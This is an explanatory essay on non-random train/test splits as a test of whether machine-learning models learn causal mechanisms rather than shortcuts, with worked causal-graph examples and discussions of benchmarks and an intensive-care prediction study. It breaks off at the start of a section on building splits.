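# Non-random train/test splits as a test of whether a causal model has learned the mechanism

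## What a random split cannot show

A train/test split divides a dataset into two parts. A learning algorithm fits a model to the training data, and an analyst then measures the model's errors on the test data, which the algorithm did not use. Most analysts split the rows at random, keeping perhaps four fifths for training and testing on the rest. A model that has only memorised its training rows does badly on the test rows, so a random split is an easy and reliable way to catch memorisation.

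A random split assigns rows to the training and test sets by chance, so both sets follow the same distribution, with the same hospitals, the same range of ages and the same quirks of data collection. The test score therefore estimates only the model's average error on more data of that kind. A model that has learned the process that produces the target can get the same score as one that has learned a pattern that happens to accompany the target in this dataset. To try to distinguish them, an analyst can use a non-overlapping split, training the model on one region, group or set of experiments and testing it on another.

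### Equal scores, different rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the other two. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. All three also work on any test set from the same source, so a random split cannot distinguish them. The network had learned the location rule, which the paper calls a shortcut, and it did no better than guessing when the researchers removed the correlation between location and shape.

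More pictures from the same source would not have helped. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that a learner can draw on infinitely many possible training points and still fail if none of them reveals the distinction that the test depends on.

Real datasets have shortcuts too. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) used a popular collection of children's chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". They gave a classifier only the properties of the image files, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings, without the pixels. Under cross-validation inside the training pool, where each fifth of the images serves once as test data, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992 (guessing gives 0.5). On the collection's official test images it scored 0.496. It is unclear from the published records why those images differ from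 the training pool. File properties do not cause pneumonia, but the cross-validation score alone would not reveal that the classifier relied on a shortcut.

A random split can also mislead about which of two models is better. *Refnd* (2026) reports predictions of how strongly peptides (short chains of amino acids) act against microbes. On a random split, a linear model's predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.60 and a neural network's at 0.66. When the split kept related peptides on the same side, both correlations fell to about 0.51, with the linear model slightly ahead.

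A drop of this sort can also occur without a shortcut. In *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library for making splits, one classifier scores 98% on a random split of a toy dataset and between 59% and 91% on five deliberately hard ones. The dataset consists of points in two interleaved crescents, with no misleading background or tell-tale file size. The hard splits just put the test points further from the training points. A random test set tends to contain close neighbours of training rows, so a model can score well by interpolating between those rows, whether or not the pattern it interpolates is causal.

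*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the same training procedure can return many models that have equally strong held-out scores but behave very differently in use. The paper gives examples from medical imaging, language processing, health records and genomics.

### Causes, symptoms and mechanisms

To say what the better model would have learned, researchers use a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the general form as

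Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ for the noise. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and not the other way round. The equation for a variable is that variable's mechanism. A causal graph is a drawing of the whole set, with an arrow from each parent to its effect.

Take the weather in a town, where thick cloud brings rain and rain brings out umbrellas. With each quantity measured as a deviation from its average, the equations might be:

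- cloud := noise with variance ½
- rain := cloud + noise with variance ½
- umbrellas := rain + noise with variance 1

(The structure comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, who leave the variance in the first two lines open and do not mention the weather.)

Suppose the task is to predict rain. One model uses cloud, the cause. Its best rule is "rain equals cloud", which is the mechanism without its noise. Another model uses umbrellas, a symptom, and its best rule is "rain equals half the umbrella count". Both models have a mean squared error of ½, so they tie on a random split. A model that uses both quantities, with a weight of ⅔ on cloud and ⅓ on umbrellas, lowers the error to ⅓. A random split therefore ranks the mechanism alone below a mixture of cause and symptom. For plain forecasting that ranking is correct, since umbrellas carry information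 about rain.

The difference appears when something changes. An intervention is an outside change to a variable's mechanism, such as a town council handing out free umbrellas. The umbrellas would not bring more rain, but any model that relies on them would forecast more. The link from cloud to rain would stay the same. Researchers call a relationship invariant when it stays the same while other things change. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with altitude and temperature. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different heights, so the two countries' data differ overall, but the temperature to expect at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both.

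Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, state that the target's conditional distribution given all of its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on any variable except the target. This may not hold if the analyst leaves out a direct cause. In the rain equations, the coefficient on cloud is 1 for any value of σ², the variance in the first two lines. When umbrellas are the only predictor, their best coefficient is σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.5 in this town and would be 0.95 in a town where σ² was 10.

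An analyst can detect a difference like that only by comparing environments, settings where some mechanisms may differ, such as two towns, two years or two experiments. A random split removes the contrast between environments. Peters and colleagues note that when all environments are identical and the variables are jointly Gaussian, as in the rain example, every set of predictors looks invariant. Two random halves of one table are identical environments in this sense. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same complaint about shuffling, which "is something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, mixed the writers across training and test data, and so discarded the evidence about which features of a digit are stable across writers.

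Here, a "spurious" pattern is a statistical link that helps prediction in the training data but is not the mechanism that produces the target. By that definition, predicting rain from umbrellas relies on a spurious pattern. A statistician would probably object, since rain does cause people to carry umbrellas, and in statistics a spurious correlation comes from coincidence or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning researchers seldom use the causal definition anyway. They call a correlation spurious when it is irrelevant to the task, when it fails on new data, when a human would not use it, or when it does harm. These definitions can conflict. For example, the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so the link between them is spurious in the statistician's sense but stable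 enough to be useful for prediction.

### What counts as non-overlap

The support of a distribution is the set of values to which it gives non-zero probability. A split is non-overlapping when the supports of the two sides have nothing in common, which Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, writes as

Supp(X_train) ∩ Supp(X_test) = ∅

The condition concerns the ranges that the training and test sets cover, not the individual values in them. Two random halves of a column of precise measurements may share no values, but they overlap because they cover the same range. The condition is also stronger than a difference in distribution. If the training set has nine sunny days for every rainy one and the test set reverses the ratio, the distributions differ but the supports are the same, so the model has at least seen both kinds of day.

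Non-overlap comes in several forms, and they make different demands on a model.

A non-random split can test a model on values outside its training range. The analyst picks a recorded variable, called the split variable, and cuts it at a threshold, training on the rows on one side and testing on those on the other, the held-out side. Nzoyem does this with air-quality data, training on ozone-sensor readings up to a cut-off and testing on the readings above it. To do well on the held-out side, a model has to extend its fitted curve into a range where it has no data. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues warn in *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) that an ordinary neural network's predictions can be arbitrarily poor in such a range unless someone builds in further knowledge of the problem.

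In a split that tests *unseen combinations of seen values*, the training data contain every value of each variable but not every pairing. A model might train on thin cloud in winter, thin cloud in summer and thick cloud in winter, and then be tested on thick cloud in summer. Netanyahu and colleagues treat this as a special case of leaving the support, and they prove that a model can succeed at it under certain conditions. Roughly, the training data must cover the other combinations, and the true relationship must be simple enough that they determine the missing one. For instance, rainfall under three of the combinations determines rainfall under the fourth if season and cloud each add a fixed amount, but not if thick summer cloud brings thunderstorms that no other combination brings.

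Some splits hold out whole groups or experiments, such as hospitals, peptide families or gene deletions, that do not occur in training. The measurements may still cover much the same range on both sides, because patients at a new hospital have ordinary ages and blood pressures. Geirhos and colleagues describe, for example, a pneumonia detector that performed well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

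### The logic of the test

If a model has learned the mechanism in a form that holds beyond the training data, and the same mechanism produced the held-out rows, then the model should predict those rows about as well as it predicts fresh rows from the training side. If it clearly fails to, at least one of those conditions is false. Success does not prove that the model has learned the mechanism, because a model can succeed for other reasons.

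The rain example shows both halves of this. Let the three models train only on days with less cloud than average and predict rain on days with more. Their mean squared errors follow from the equations, for straight-line models with plenty of data:

| Model | Random split | Train on thin cloud, test on thick cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud only (the mechanism) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Umbrellas only | 0.50 | 0.86 |
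| Cloud and umbrellas | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Training on thin-cloud days and testing on thick-cloud days distinguishes a model that relies on the cause from one that relies on the symptom. On thin-cloud days, a crowd of umbrellas often means nervous pedestrians rather than heavy rain, so the umbrella model learns to discount it and then predicts too little rain on thick-cloud days. Its inputs need not look unusual, since many of the same umbrella counts occur on both kinds of day. Testing on fresh thin-cloud days would not have revealed the problem either, because the umbrella model's error there is 0.41, lower than the mechanism's 0.50.

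The model in the bottom row, which uses both cloud and umbrellas, passes the split with a lower error than the mechanism itself. It passes because choosing days by their cloud doesn't change people's umbrella habits, so the expected rain for a given cloud and umbrella count is the same on both sides of the cut. If the council handed out enough umbrellas to raise the count by three units every day, whatever the weather, the combined model's error would rise from 0.33 to 1.33, while the cloud model's would stay at 0.50. The split could not have revealed this weakness because it selected days without changing any mechanism.

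A model can also succeed on real data without learning the mechanism. In Nzoyem's air-quality test, the model predicts one chemical sensor's reading from another's. Neither reading causes the other, since both sensors respond to the surrounding air. Yet a standard neural network had a mean squared error of 0.32 on the training range and 0.23 on the unseen range. Raw errors also depend on how much the readings vary in each range, so the lower figure does not prove that the model got better. The network passed the test because the link between the sensors held well enough past the cut-off.

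A pass is therefore good evidence that a model does not rely on a suspected spurious pattern if a model that did would very probably have failed. It is almost no evidence if such a model would have passed anyway. Passing the cloud split is strong evidence against the umbrella-only model but no evidence against the mixture.

A model can fail a non-random split even when it uses the right cause, because it may not have learned the relation "in a form that holds beyond the training data". *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) considers the case where the inputs are causes of the target and only the distribution of the inputs changes. The true relation between input and target then stays the same, but a fitted rule may still need to change, because learning from finite data favours simple functions that fit well where the data are dense. For example, if rainfall rose steeply once clouds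 passed a certain thickness, a straight line fitted to thin-cloud days would miss the rise, even though the model used the right cause. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) states that ordinary training, which minimises average error on the data at hand, has "a priori no reason to generalize" outside the support of those data. A failure is therefore evidence against the fitted model as a whole, and further work is needed to find out whether the model used the wrong cause or fitted the wrong curve to the right one.

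### Where the idea came from

Schölkopf and colleagues trace the causal half of the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed in the 1940s that changing one structural equation leaves the others unchanged. In 2015, Peters and colleagues turned that assumption into a method of discovery that searches for sets of predictors whose relation to the target stays the same across environments.

The other half grew out of distrust of high test scores. Geirhos and colleagues list older names for the problem, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. By 2020 they were recommending tests on data that differ systematically from the training set. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues argued in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) that random splits make language models look better than they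 are. Deliberately non-random splits of a single natural dataset had become common enough in language research that *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, gave them their own category.

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) combined non-random splits with a test for a learned mechanism in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They made the training and test distributions of their image benchmark completely disjoint and reasoned that a model with the correct mechanism should still generalise to the test set. They credit several earlier papers, published between 2018 and 2021, with treating correct generalisation as a necessary condition for having learned a mechanism. Jiang, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Structural Hypothesis Testing and Data Generation Models*, proposed using deliberate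 splits to compare rival causal graphs.

Even so, deliberate splits have not become as routine as random ones. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that an analyst can test a model on data of the same kind by dividing the rows at random, but testing it under a shift requires deciding how to divide the dataset to produce the shift, how to describe it, and whether any model could be expected to handle it.

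## Choosing the variable to split on

An analyst can split the rows on any recorded variable, but the same fitted model may pass or fail depending on whether that variable is a cause of the target, a symptom of it or the target itself. With one of the splits below, only the model that uses the cause fails.

### Selection is not intervention

Let V be the split variable and S the side that a row goes to, training or held-out. If an analyst splits the weather data at a certain cloud thickness, V is cloud thickness and the threshold determines S from V. The rows existed before the analyst picked the threshold, so the threshold had no effect on cloud, rain or umbrellas. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from V to S and no arrow leaves S.

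An intervention reverses the arrow. If the council hands out free umbrellas from July onwards, the half of the year determines which equation produces the umbrella count, so an arrow runs from S to umbrellas. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* uses the same convention for medical data. An arrow from S to a variable means the populations themselves differ in that variable, and an arrow from a variable to S means the difference comes from how the data was sampled.

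According to *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025), intervening on a cause changes the distribution of the effect but not the distribution of the effect given the cause. Intervening on an effect doesn't change the distribution of the cause, but it does change the distribution of the cause given the effect. An analyst who knows that someone intervened can therefore work out which variable is the cause. Selection doesn't follow this rule, so it doesn't reveal the causal direction. For example, holding out the days with the most umbrellas removes rainy and cloudy days from the training data, although umbrellas cause neither rain nor cloud.

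Medical statisticians draw a related distinction between generalisability and transportability. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026) call a prediction model generalisable if it keeps its performance in a larger population that shares one data-generating process with the patients it was built on, and transportable if it does so in a separate population with a different process. Their example is a model of heart-disease risk built on patients in Manchester hospitals. Using it in all UK hospitals requires generalisability, and using it in primary care requires transportability. Splitting one dataset at a threshold can test only generalisability.

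### When the relation to the target stays the same

Let Y be the target and W the set of predictors that a model uses. The relation between them is invariant when

P(Y | W, S = training) = P(Y | W, S = held-out)

Equivalently, Y is independent of S given W, meaning that once W is known, the side of the split a row came from gives no further information about Y.

If W contains V, and V is not Y, no causal knowledge is needed. W already determines the side, so S cannot add any information. A single relation between W and Y covers both sides, whether the other predictors are causes, symptoms or unrelated to Y. This is why the model that used both cloud and umbrellas passed the cloud split. Such a model can still fail because its fitted curve has the wrong shape beyond the threshold, but not because it uses the wrong predictors.

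If W does not contain V, the analyst needs a causal graph. The method is to trace every path between S and Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether the predictors in W block it. Two rules cover the possibilities:

- A variable that passes influence along the path (A → B → C) or sends it both ways (A ← B → C) blocks the path if it is in W.
- A variable where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), called a collider, blocks the path only if neither it nor any of its effects is in W.

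The rule for colliders is less intuitive. Knowing the value of a collider links its causes, even if they are otherwise unrelated. For example, rain and umbrella giveaways both raise the umbrella count, and the two may be unrelated. But someone who sees a street full of umbrellas and learns that nobody was giving them away will infer rain.

If W blocks every path between S and Y, Y is independent of S given W. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) proved in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that an analyst who knows the graph can recover the population's P(Y | W) from selected rows, without further data or assumptions, if and only if W blocks all these paths. Otherwise, neither more selected rows nor a different estimation technique will help. This result applies to the training side of a split because it is a selected sample.

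They apply the check to several small graphs in which a treatment affects an outcome. The relation of outcome to treatment is recoverable if only the treatment influences who enters the data, but not if the outcome does. It is also recoverable if age influences both who gets the treatment and who enters the data, because the treatment blocks the path from age to the outcome. But if an unrecorded factor such as frailty also influences both treatment and outcome, the relation is no longer recoverable. Treatment is then a collider between age and frailty, so including it as a predictor opens a path from entry into the data, through age and frailty, to the outcome.

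The theorem assumes that every combination of values has some chance of appearing in the selected data. A threshold on a predictor breaks that assumption. The relation is the same on both sides of the threshold, but the training data cover only part of it.

Peters and colleagues give a shorter rule for models that use all the direct causes of the target, Y. If an analyst splits purely observational data on any variable U that is neither Y nor a direct or indirect effect of Y, the distribution of Y given its direct causes will be the same on both sides. Choosing something that happened before Y ensures that U meets this condition. They also expect the method to detect more if U is not one of the direct causes. That fits the case where W contains V, since a split can reveal less about a model's other predictors when the model already includes more of the split variable.

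### A worked example

Take a chain in which X causes Y and Y causes Z:

- X := noise
- Y := X + noise
- Z := Y + noise

All three noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. X causes the target Y, and Z is a symptom of Y. Three linear models predict Y from X, from Z and from both. With plenty of random training data, they learn the rules X, ⅔Z and ½X + ½Z. The table gives their mean squared errors under three ways of splitting the rows. The last line gives their errors under a true intervention, which replaces Z with independent noise of variance 3 after the models are trained on ordinary data.

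| Test data | X only | Z only | X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Top quarter of X | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| Top quarter of Z | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Z replaced by noise | 1.00 | 3.33 | 2.00 |

When the analyst holds out the top quarter of X, the symptom model fails for the same reason as the umbrella model does on thick-cloud days. Its slope falls from 0.67 to 0.61, and its predictions for the held-out quarter are too low.

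Holding out the top quarter of Z instead makes only the causal model fail. This happens because of what *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2011) calls a virtual collider. Y has two parents, X and a noise term that causal diagrams usually omit. Z is an effect of Y, so selecting on Z links X to the noise. A row with a high X stays in the training data only if the noise in Y or Z is low enough to keep Z under the threshold. The causal model therefore learns Y = 0.82X − 0.29 instead of Y = X, and its predictions for the held-out rows are far too low. An analyst who assumed that the failing model was the one using the shortcut would reject the causal model and keep the one that relies on Z, an effect of Y.

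The intervention gives a different ranking from every split in the table, as the free umbrellas did for the weather models. It breaks the link between Z and Y, but the link is intact in every row that a split selects. The new values of Z have the same mean and variance as the old ones, so no plot of Z alone would show the change.

*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* sorts differences between datasets into three basic types: covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift. These are usually defined as changes in the predictors, in how common each outcome is, and in the relation between predictors and outcome. Inferring causes from these labels is risky. In the example, holding out the top quarter of X is a covariate shift for the X-only model. For the Z-only model, the same split looks like a concept shift because the relation of Y to Z differs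 between the two sides, even though every mechanism is the same.

### Splitting on another cause of the symptom

The model that mixes cause and symptom passes both splits in the table because it uses both split variables. The analyst can choose a better variable if the dataset records something else that influences the symptom. Suppose the noise in Z is a recorded variable Q, so that Z = Y + Q. In the weather example, Q might be the number of umbrellas that shops gave away that day. The analyst leaves Q out of the predictors and holds out the quarter of the rows with the highest Q. The errors are 1.00 for the model that uses only X, 2.03 for the one that uses only Z, and 1.44 for the one that uses both.

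This is the same ranking as under the intervention, even though the split only selects rows. Nothing else in the graph influences Q, so selecting rows by Q gives the same data as setting Q by hand. The path from S to Y is S ← Q → Z ← Y. Z is a collider on that path, so the split can make any model that uses Z less accurate, but it doesn't affect a model that omits Z. Adding Q to the predictors would remove this weakness, as it should, because the model could then subtract the effect of the giveaways on Z.

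The split variable therefore has to affect the suspected shortcut by a path that does not go through the target. Making the two sides look different is not enough. *Splytters* reports a split of movie-review sentences in which a classifier could tell the two sides apart almost perfectly, yet the tested model's accuracy dropped by 0.0 points. Sentences averaged 7.2 words on one side and 15.3 on the other, but the model happened to be about equally accurate on short and long sentences.

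### Holding out the rows where a cue misleads

Often the analyst suspects that a model will rely on a particular cue, such as the background of a photograph or a giveaway word. An obvious test is to train on the rows where the cue agrees with the label and hold out the rows where it disagrees. A model that relies on the cue should do very badly on the held-out rows.

In an example dataset, the label is "yes" half the time. A cause and a cue each match the label in 90% of rows, and they are independent of each other once the label is known. One rule predicts the label from the cause alone, and another predicts it from the cue alone.

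| Rows held out | Cause rule | Cue rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 90% |
| Cue disagrees with label | 90% | 0% |
| Cause disagrees with label | 0% | 90% |

When the held-out rows are those where the cue disagrees with the label, the cause rule still scores 90% and the cue rule falls to 0%. This doesn't show which variable is the cause, because the 0% comes from how the analyst chose the rows. Swapping the roles of the two variables exactly reverses the scores, as the bottom line of the results shows. The data in this example are perfectly symmetrical between cause and cue, so no calculation on the dataset could tell which is which. That knowledge has to come from outside the data, for example from a doctor who knows that the file size of an X-ray cannot cause pneumonia.

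Once the analyst removes every training row where the cue and the outcome disagree, the cue is right in 100% of the remaining rows and the cause in 90%. A procedure that minimises training error will choose the cue, and so would a sensible person who had seen only those rows. A failure here shows that the procedure had no other reason to prefer the cause, but not that it would have relied on the cue as much in the original data, where the cue sometimes misled.

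Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, turned this kind of split into a general method for language datasets, which they call a bias-amplified split. They keep the dataset's original division into training and test data, then remove the "anti-biased" rows from the training part and the "biased" rows from the test part. They tried three ways of finding the anti-biased rows:

- Train a model and record its average confidence in the correct label over the course of training. The rows with the lowest confidence count as anti-biased.
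- Do the same with a model that receives only part of the input, such as one of the two sentences in a task about whether one sentence follows from another.
- Group the rows by how a trained model represents them. Within each group, the rows that do not have the commonest label count as anti-biased.

The effects were large, especially with the grouping method. On MultiNLI, a dataset for the two-sentence task, a language model trained on the full training set scored 90.4% on the ordinary test data and 71.9% on the anti-biased rows. After training on biased rows only, it scored 50.5% on the anti-biased rows. A random training subset of the same size gave 71.9%, so the fall did not come from having less data. On QQP, a duplicate-question task, accuracy on the anti-biased rows fell from 71.8% with a random subset to 31.3% with the biased one. It was below 50%, worse than chance, for both duplicates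 and non-duplicates. This is a milder version of the 0% in the example, since a model that follows a cue will be systematically wrong on rows where the cue points to the wrong answer.

Reif and Schwartz discuss whether it is reasonable to remove every counterexample from the training data, and they also tested putting some back. Restoring 20% of the anti-biased training rows closed about half of the gap, but the gap shrank more slowly as more were restored. Keeping some counterexamples lets an analyst test whether a model can learn from a few, but the split then no longer fully separates the two kinds of row.

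Their methods need no prior knowledge of the task, which makes them easy to apply but weakens any causal conclusion. An example can be hard to learn because it contains a misleading cue, is subtle or was mislabelled. The partial-input method seems the most likely to find true shortcuts, since one sentence alone should not reveal whether it follows from another. Even then, the pattern is spurious because of how the task is defined, not because the model fails.

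The test sets are also small. The anti-biased rows made up 13–21% of the original test data, which Reif and Schwartz consider too few for reliable evaluation when the original test set is small. The *Splytters* library offers a version that starts with the anti-biased rows and adds their nearest neighbours until the test set reaches a chosen size. This version produced the largest drop of any method on three of five text-classification datasets. But the cue may well be right on the added rows, so the score no longer isolates the cue's effect.

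### Splitting on the target

The split on disagreements uses the label to choose the rows, and an analyst can go further by splitting on the target alone, for example by training on days with little rain and testing on days with a lot. In general no set of predictors is then safe, because S depends directly on Y. In the chain example, holding out the top quarter of Y raises the error from 1.00 to 2.89 for the X-only model, from 0.67 to 1.72 for the Z-only model and from 0.50 to 1.17 for the combined model. All three predict too low because they were trained without high values of Y, and the X-only model, which is the causal one, has the largest error.

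Bareinboim and colleagues use a small construction to prove that bias from selecting on the outcome cannot be corrected. For example, suppose that half of all patients recover, regardless of treatment. If the data include 90% of those who recover and 30% of those who don't, then 75% of the patients in the data recover. Another population with a true recovery rate of 75% and no selection would produce identical data, so no method can tell the two apart.

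There is an exception when the predictors determine the target exactly. Schott and colleagues trained models to read properties such as size from pictures of objects, with small and medium objects in training and large ones in the test. Size is both the target and the split variable, but the objects' properties determine each picture without noise, and no two sets of properties give the same picture. A picture therefore determines the size in both training and test, so the relation is invariant and a perfect model would pass. The models they tested failed because they tended to predict a size within the range they had seen in training.

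With a yes-or-no target, splitting on the target alone would leave only one answer in the training data. VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images, instead splits on the combination of answer and question type. It sorts questions into 65 types by their opening words, groups the examples by type and answer, and assigns whole groups to training or test. If most questions of one type have the answer "yes" in training, most have "no" in the test. This was meant to penalise models that guess from the question without using the image.

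*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) shows the problem with a benchmark that split its data partly by answer. The answer frequencies in the training and test sets were roughly the inverse of each other, so a method could score well by favoring answers that were rare in training. Most of the methods published for the benchmark relied on how its makers had built the split. A baseline that drew answers at random, without using the image, beat the best published methods on some question types.

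The split on disagreements can have the same flaw. Suppose the cue in the earlier example matches "yes" labels 99% of the time and "no" labels 81% of the time, which still averages 90%. Then 95% of the disagreements have the label "no", and a model that always answers "no" scores 95%, more than the cause rule's 90%. Counting the labels on both sides before interpreting the scores would reveal this imbalance.

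Splitting on the target can be useful, for example when a flood forecaster needs to know whether a model trained on ordinary rivers can predict a record flood. But a failure shows only that the model did not predict the higher values, and that is poor evidence about which predictors are causes.

### Splitting on an omitted cause

Sometimes the split variable influences the target, but the model does not use it. Suppose Y = X + U + noise, where X and U are independent, and X, U and the noise each have variance 1. A model that predicts Y from X alone has an error of 2.00 on a random split. If the analyst holds out the top quarter of U, the error rises to 4.11.

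X is a true cause, and the model has correctly learned its slope of 1. The model fails on the held-out side because U is higher there on average, which makes every prediction too low by about the same amount. If subtracting a constant from the held-out errors corrects most of the failure, an omitted variable is a more likely explanation than a spurious predictor. In the example, subtracting a constant reduces the held-out error to 1.24, and adding U to the predictors instead reduces the error to 1.00 on both sides of the cut.

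This kind of failure is still useful because it shows that the list of predictors is incomplete, but it is not evidence against X. The risk is greatest with convenient split variables such as season, region or age, which tend to influence many things.

### Splitting on an environment label

Splitting on a label such as hospital, year or experiment number, unlike splitting on the target or an omitted cause, can put different mechanisms in the training and test sets. The split preserves a difference that already existed. Peters and colleagues count as environments ordinary observation, a known intervention on a known variable, a random intervention on an unknown variable, and observation under changed conditions. The intervention may fix a variable at a value or only shift or rescale its noise.

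Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, draw such data with an arrow from S into each variable whose mechanism might differ between environments. Different environment labels don't guarantee that any mechanism differs. If two hospitals treat, measure and record in the same way, for example, holding one out is little better than a random split. If the environments differ only in the distribution of X, the model in the chain example that mixes X and Z will pass, just as it passes a cut on X. The split can expose reliance on a symptom only if the environments differ in how that symptom arises.

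Jalaldoust and colleagues give an example with two training environments and a new one. A classifier that uses only the direct causes of the target is wrong 20% of the time in all three. Another adds a predictor whose mechanism changes between environments, and its error is 1% and 4% in the training environments but 49% in the new one. A third uses only an effect of the target whose mechanism stays the same, and its error is 3–5% in all three. A model can therefore pass a test across environments without using any causes of the target.

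Environment labels can also mix selection with intervention. Very ill patients may go to a specialist hospital that treats them differently, so the hospital label has an arrow into it from severity and other arrows out of it. *When Selection Meets Intervention* describes a hypothetical trial whose participants all have Alzheimer's disease. In this example, blood glucose and hearing are unrelated in the general population, but both contribute to the disease, so selecting patients makes them statistically dependent. The doctors then lower glucose in one group. This leaves the distribution of hearing unchanged but changes the distribution of hearing at a given glucose level. One would expect the same pattern if hearing influenced glucose, so a standard algorithm would draw a false arrow from hearing to glucose.

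The mistake arises because the standard graph treats selection as if it followed treatment, when the doctors selected patients first and intervened afterwards. Before holding out an environment, an analyst should therefore ask how rows came to be in it, and whether that happened before or after the mechanisms changed.

### Intensive-care patients over 75

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents cDEEP, a model that predicts six outcomes in intensive care, including kidney injury, sepsis and death, up to 24 hours ahead. For each outcome, an algorithm searches 39 recorded variables for direct causes and keeps between 17 and 27. A second version, cDEEP-full, uses all 39.

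The researchers trained on patients aged 75 or under and tested on patients aged 76 or over. The younger group had 135,810 patients with a median age of 59 at admission, some of whom they set aside for validation and ordinary testing. The older group had 51,617 patients with a median age of 83. Death ended 4.8% of admissions in the younger group and 8.2% in the older group.

Cheng and colleagues use a theorem to justify including only causes in the model. If the graph is correct and the datasets differ because of interventions on variables other than the outcome, a model that uses only the outcome's direct causes has the lowest worst-case error. The theorem is sound, but an age threshold is not an intervention, because it separates older patients from younger ones without changing how creatinine or blood pressure arises in them.

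Age is also one of the 39 variables, so for cDEEP-full, W contains V. The relation between predictors and outcome is therefore the same on both sides of the split, whether the other 38 variables are causes, symptoms or neither. There is no reason to expect a penalty for including non-causal variables, and cDEEP-full did even better than cDEEP on the older patients. The researchers suggest that the extra variables hold information that the causal ones lack. That is plausible, and it also happens in the chain example, where the model with both X and Z beats the cause alone when the top quarter of X is the test set.

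In a structural causal model, age can be an input to the equation for kidney injury, and the equation can make the effect of blood pressure depend on age. The same mechanism then covers younger and older patients, even though an older kidney responds differently to the same drop in blood pressure. Because the training data contain no older patients, the age split tests how well the model extends what it learned to them. That is useful for a hospital with many older patients, but it doesn't show whether the model has found the causes.

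For cDEEP, how to interpret the test result depends on whether the algorithm kept age as a cause of the outcome being predicted. If it did, the relation is again the same on both sides of the split. Otherwise, age may be an omitted cause, and the model could fail even if every variable it uses is a true cause.

A split by age may not reveal that a selected variable is a marker of the outcome rather than a cause. The algorithm counted creatinine among the causes of kidney injury, but creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. That makes it a good predictor, and doctors use it to diagnose the injury, as the study notes. The algorithm could not have drawn the arrow the other way, because the study assumes that outcomes cannot cause the recorded variables. High accuracy in patients over 75 is not evidence that the arrow is right, since creatinine presumably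 marks kidney trouble at any age.

Cheng and colleagues also split by admission date, training on patients admitted before 2014 and testing on those admitted later, and they report similar conclusions. This is closer to a test of their theorem, because the date is not among the predictors and treatments, equipment and record-keeping can all change over the years. But they don't identify any mechanisms that changed in 2014, so the models may have worked despite real changes, or little may have changed. The study also pools two large databases, so splitting by date could alter the mix of hospitals as well. The test would be more informative if the split fell at a known change affecting one suspected symptom, such as a new way of measuring it.

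### Which split to use

The table is for cases where the analyst has recorded the direct causes of the target and no hidden factor influences both those causes and the target.

| Split on | What stays the same on both sides | What the split can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A cause of the target | The target given any predictors that include that cause | Reliance on a symptom alone, but not on a mixture of cause and symptom |
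| Another cause of the symptom, left out of the predictors | The target given its direct causes | Any reliance on the symptom, including a mixture |
| A symptom of the target | The target given any predictors that include that symptom | Little about causes, since the causal model may be the only one to fail |
| Rows where a cue disagrees with the label | Depends on how the cue's errors arise | Reliance on a cue already known to be spurious |
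| The target | Nothing in general, unless the predictors determine the target | Whether the model can predict values or answers that were missing from training |
| An omitted cause | The target given predictors that include the omitted cause | That the model lacks a predictor |
| An environment label | The target given its direct causes, if the target's own mechanism is unchanged | Reliance on relations that differ between the environments |

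## Building the split

After choosing a split variable, the analyst needs a rule that assigns every row to the training or test set. Common rules hold out the end of a range, values in the middle of it, combinations of values, or whole groups of similar rows. A model can predict well on one kind of held-out data and poorly on another.

### Three splits of one grid

Suppose two factors, such as the size and height of an object in a picture, each take the values 1 to 10, and the dataset has one row for every pair. That makes a grid of 100 cells. Schott and colleagues built their image benchmark from larger grids of this kind, using three rules that also work on the small one:

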